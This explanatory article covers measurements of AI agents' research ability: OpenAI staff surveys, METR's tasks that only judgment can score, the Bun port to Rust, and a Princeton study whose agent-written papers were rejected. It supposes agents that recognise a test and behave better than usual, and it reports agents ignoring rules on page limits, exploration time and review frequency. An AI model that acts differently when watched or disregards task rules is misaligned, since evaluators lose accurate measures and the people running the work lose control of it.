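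In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. In a smaller poll, 27 out of 28 preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product, but they suggest that the agents are useful for tasks longer than 16 minutes.

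More work by agents has not yet produced an obvious jump in OpenAI's results. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the difference may not be meaningful. METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic.

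### Work that only judgment can score

METR's November update included judgment tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR, or if the first finding applies to older models. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but aren't yet dependable at it.

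It is hard to train a model to design evaluations because a poor evaluation can look like a good one. Suppose a model designs a test of whether agents report their own mistakes. The instructions are clear and the scoring program runs. Researchers notice only after trying it on several agents that the agents can tell it is a test and behave better than usual. A reviewer might have spotted the flaw in advance, but the reviewer's score is a prediction of how well the test will work.

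Philosophical arguments can't even be tested that way. Researchers have to grade them against other people's judgments, so a model's score depends partly on whose judgments the researchers chose. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers suggest a similar mixture of weakness and improvement. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra credited humans with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One of their ideas began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

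Interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that one interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Researchers' memories of who thought of what are imprecise, and a few anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a growth rate. The anecdotes do count against the view that models contribute only to work a program can score.

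### A software port and two rejected papers

In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer in charge. Agents had already done other large software projects with very precise specifications. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a giant game, each of which would take a person many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than one would expect from the agents' measured horizons.

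The same month, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, reported a very different result. Peter Kirgis and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton, asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents the questions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering and wrote two papers. The researchers who had supplied the questions reviewed both papers and firmly rejected them.

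Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they gave up their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed course after that. Each finished with hours to spare and more than half of its budget for model use unspent, so a lack of time or budget doesn't explain the result.

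Both projects were long by human standards, but they differed in how soon and how clearly the agents could learn that something was wrong. Someone porting a program can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the outputs. Any difference points to a fault, and another run shows whether a repair worked. The feedback delay is therefore minutes, even though the task length is months. If a full round of tests takes ten minutes, 11 days leave room for nearly 1,600 rounds. The old program also determines most of what the new one should do, and its existing parts provide a natural way to divide the work.

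Experts judged the research agents' work only once, after it was finished. AI tools reviewed it along the way and raised many of the same objections. When a reviewer calls the evidence weak, an agent still has to decide whether to run a better experiment, drop the idea or admit the weakness in the text. The agents mostly added caveats. Their problem was therefore poor judgment in using the early feedback, as well as the delay in getting the experts' verdict.

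The agents also exceeded a strict page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. A program can check for all of these failures, so ordinary reinforcement learning could plausibly correct them. It is much harder to reward an agent for persisting with a promising idea after a bad first result, because persisting is often a mistake.

The study is small, covering only two research questions, and Kirgis's team acknowledges its biases. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. They had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had six days. Human researchers often have papers rejected, so a rejection alone would prove little. The logs are better evidence because they show agents dropping good ideas for bad reasons.

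The contrast with Bun isn't a controlled experiment either. An engineer directed the port, which may explain some of its success, while the research agents worked alone. OpenAI's figures also don't fully fit the explanation. Inference code has the lowest success rate in the table, even though engineers can test it for speed and correct output. Communication has one of the highest, although people often disagree about what good writing is. The inference tasks may have been longer or required knowledge of OpenAI's systems that the agents lacked. An AI judge may also score well-written messages too highly.

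A better test would change only the feedback. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same research question, with an expert commenting every few hours for one group and only at the end for the other. They could also have agents port a program without letting them run the original. If quick, clear feedback matters most, the group with frequent comments should do considerably better research, and the port should go much worse than when agents can run the original.
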